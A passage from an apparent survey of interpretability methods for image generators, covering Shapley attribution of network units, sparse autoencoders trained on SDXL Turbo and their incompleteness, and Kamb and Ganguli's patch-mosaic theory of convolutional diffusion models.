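The paper lists no journal or conference and appears to have no peer-reviewed version or published reply, so its figures rest on the group's own experiments.

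### Other ways to account for the whole

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) keeps single units but gives up consistency. The method switches off many combinations of units and calculates each unit's Shapley value for every output, including each pixel of an image. Exact Shapley values add up to the units' total effect, so they account for every pixel, however strongly the units interact. But they don't show how the units combine. For example, a door unit would get some credit for each pixel of a door, but the values wouldn't show that the door needed a wall.

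Sparse autoencoders can break a network's computation into features that recur across images. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained them on SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that can make an image in a single step. Its network contains transformer blocks that bring the text prompt into the image, and each block adds an update to the values at every position of a grid. In their best version, they approximated each update as a sum of up to 160 features from a dictionary of 5,120. They could change a chosen area of the picture by adding or subtracting a feature there. By moving features from one image's computation into another's, they could transfer visual details more finely than by moving single neurons.

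These features are more useful than lists of patches, but they don't account for everything in an image. Their sum is only approximate, and the dictionaries cover four of the 11 blocks. Allowing more features per position always captured more of the variation, and larger dictionaries tended to as well, so the experiments don't show a size at which a dictionary would be complete.

Research on language models suggests that there may be no such size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of them improved the smaller autoencoder's performance, so its dictionary had missed information. The researchers also trained autoencoders on the dictionary entries themselves and found that entries could be broken into smaller pieces, so the entries were not basic units either.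 *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) observes that an autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct activations, so the reconstruction error determines what its dictionary represents. A feature that matters greatly to the picture but adds little to the size of the activation could easily be left out.

The most accurate account of whole images comes from *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024), and it doesn't use units, directions or components. Kamb and Ganguli asked why these models produce new pictures, since a model that reached the optimum of its training objective would only reproduce its training images. They identify two constraints that prevent this. A convolutional network computes each part of a picture from its immediate surroundings, and it applies the same rule at every position.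 In their theory, a model with these constraints assembles a mosaic of patches from different training images.

After calibrating a single setting that varies over the denoising steps, Kamb and Ganguli predicted the pictures that trained models would generate. The median r², the share of pixel variation that the prediction captures, was between 0.94 and 0.96 on four datasets of small images. Predicting a picture is a harder test than the one Chen and colleagues set, because their decomposition starts from the finished picture. The theory was less accurate for models that also contain attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect one another. For these models, the median r² was about 0.77 on CIFAR-10. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that attention helps turn a mosaic of local patches into a coherent object.

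The theory can't be applied directly to GANs. The ideal solution to diffusion training determines which image each sample of noise becomes, so the researchers could work out how the two constraints change that image. With a GAN, there is no such image to compare with the generator's output, because the ideal solution determines only the overall distribution of images and not which latent vector produces each one.
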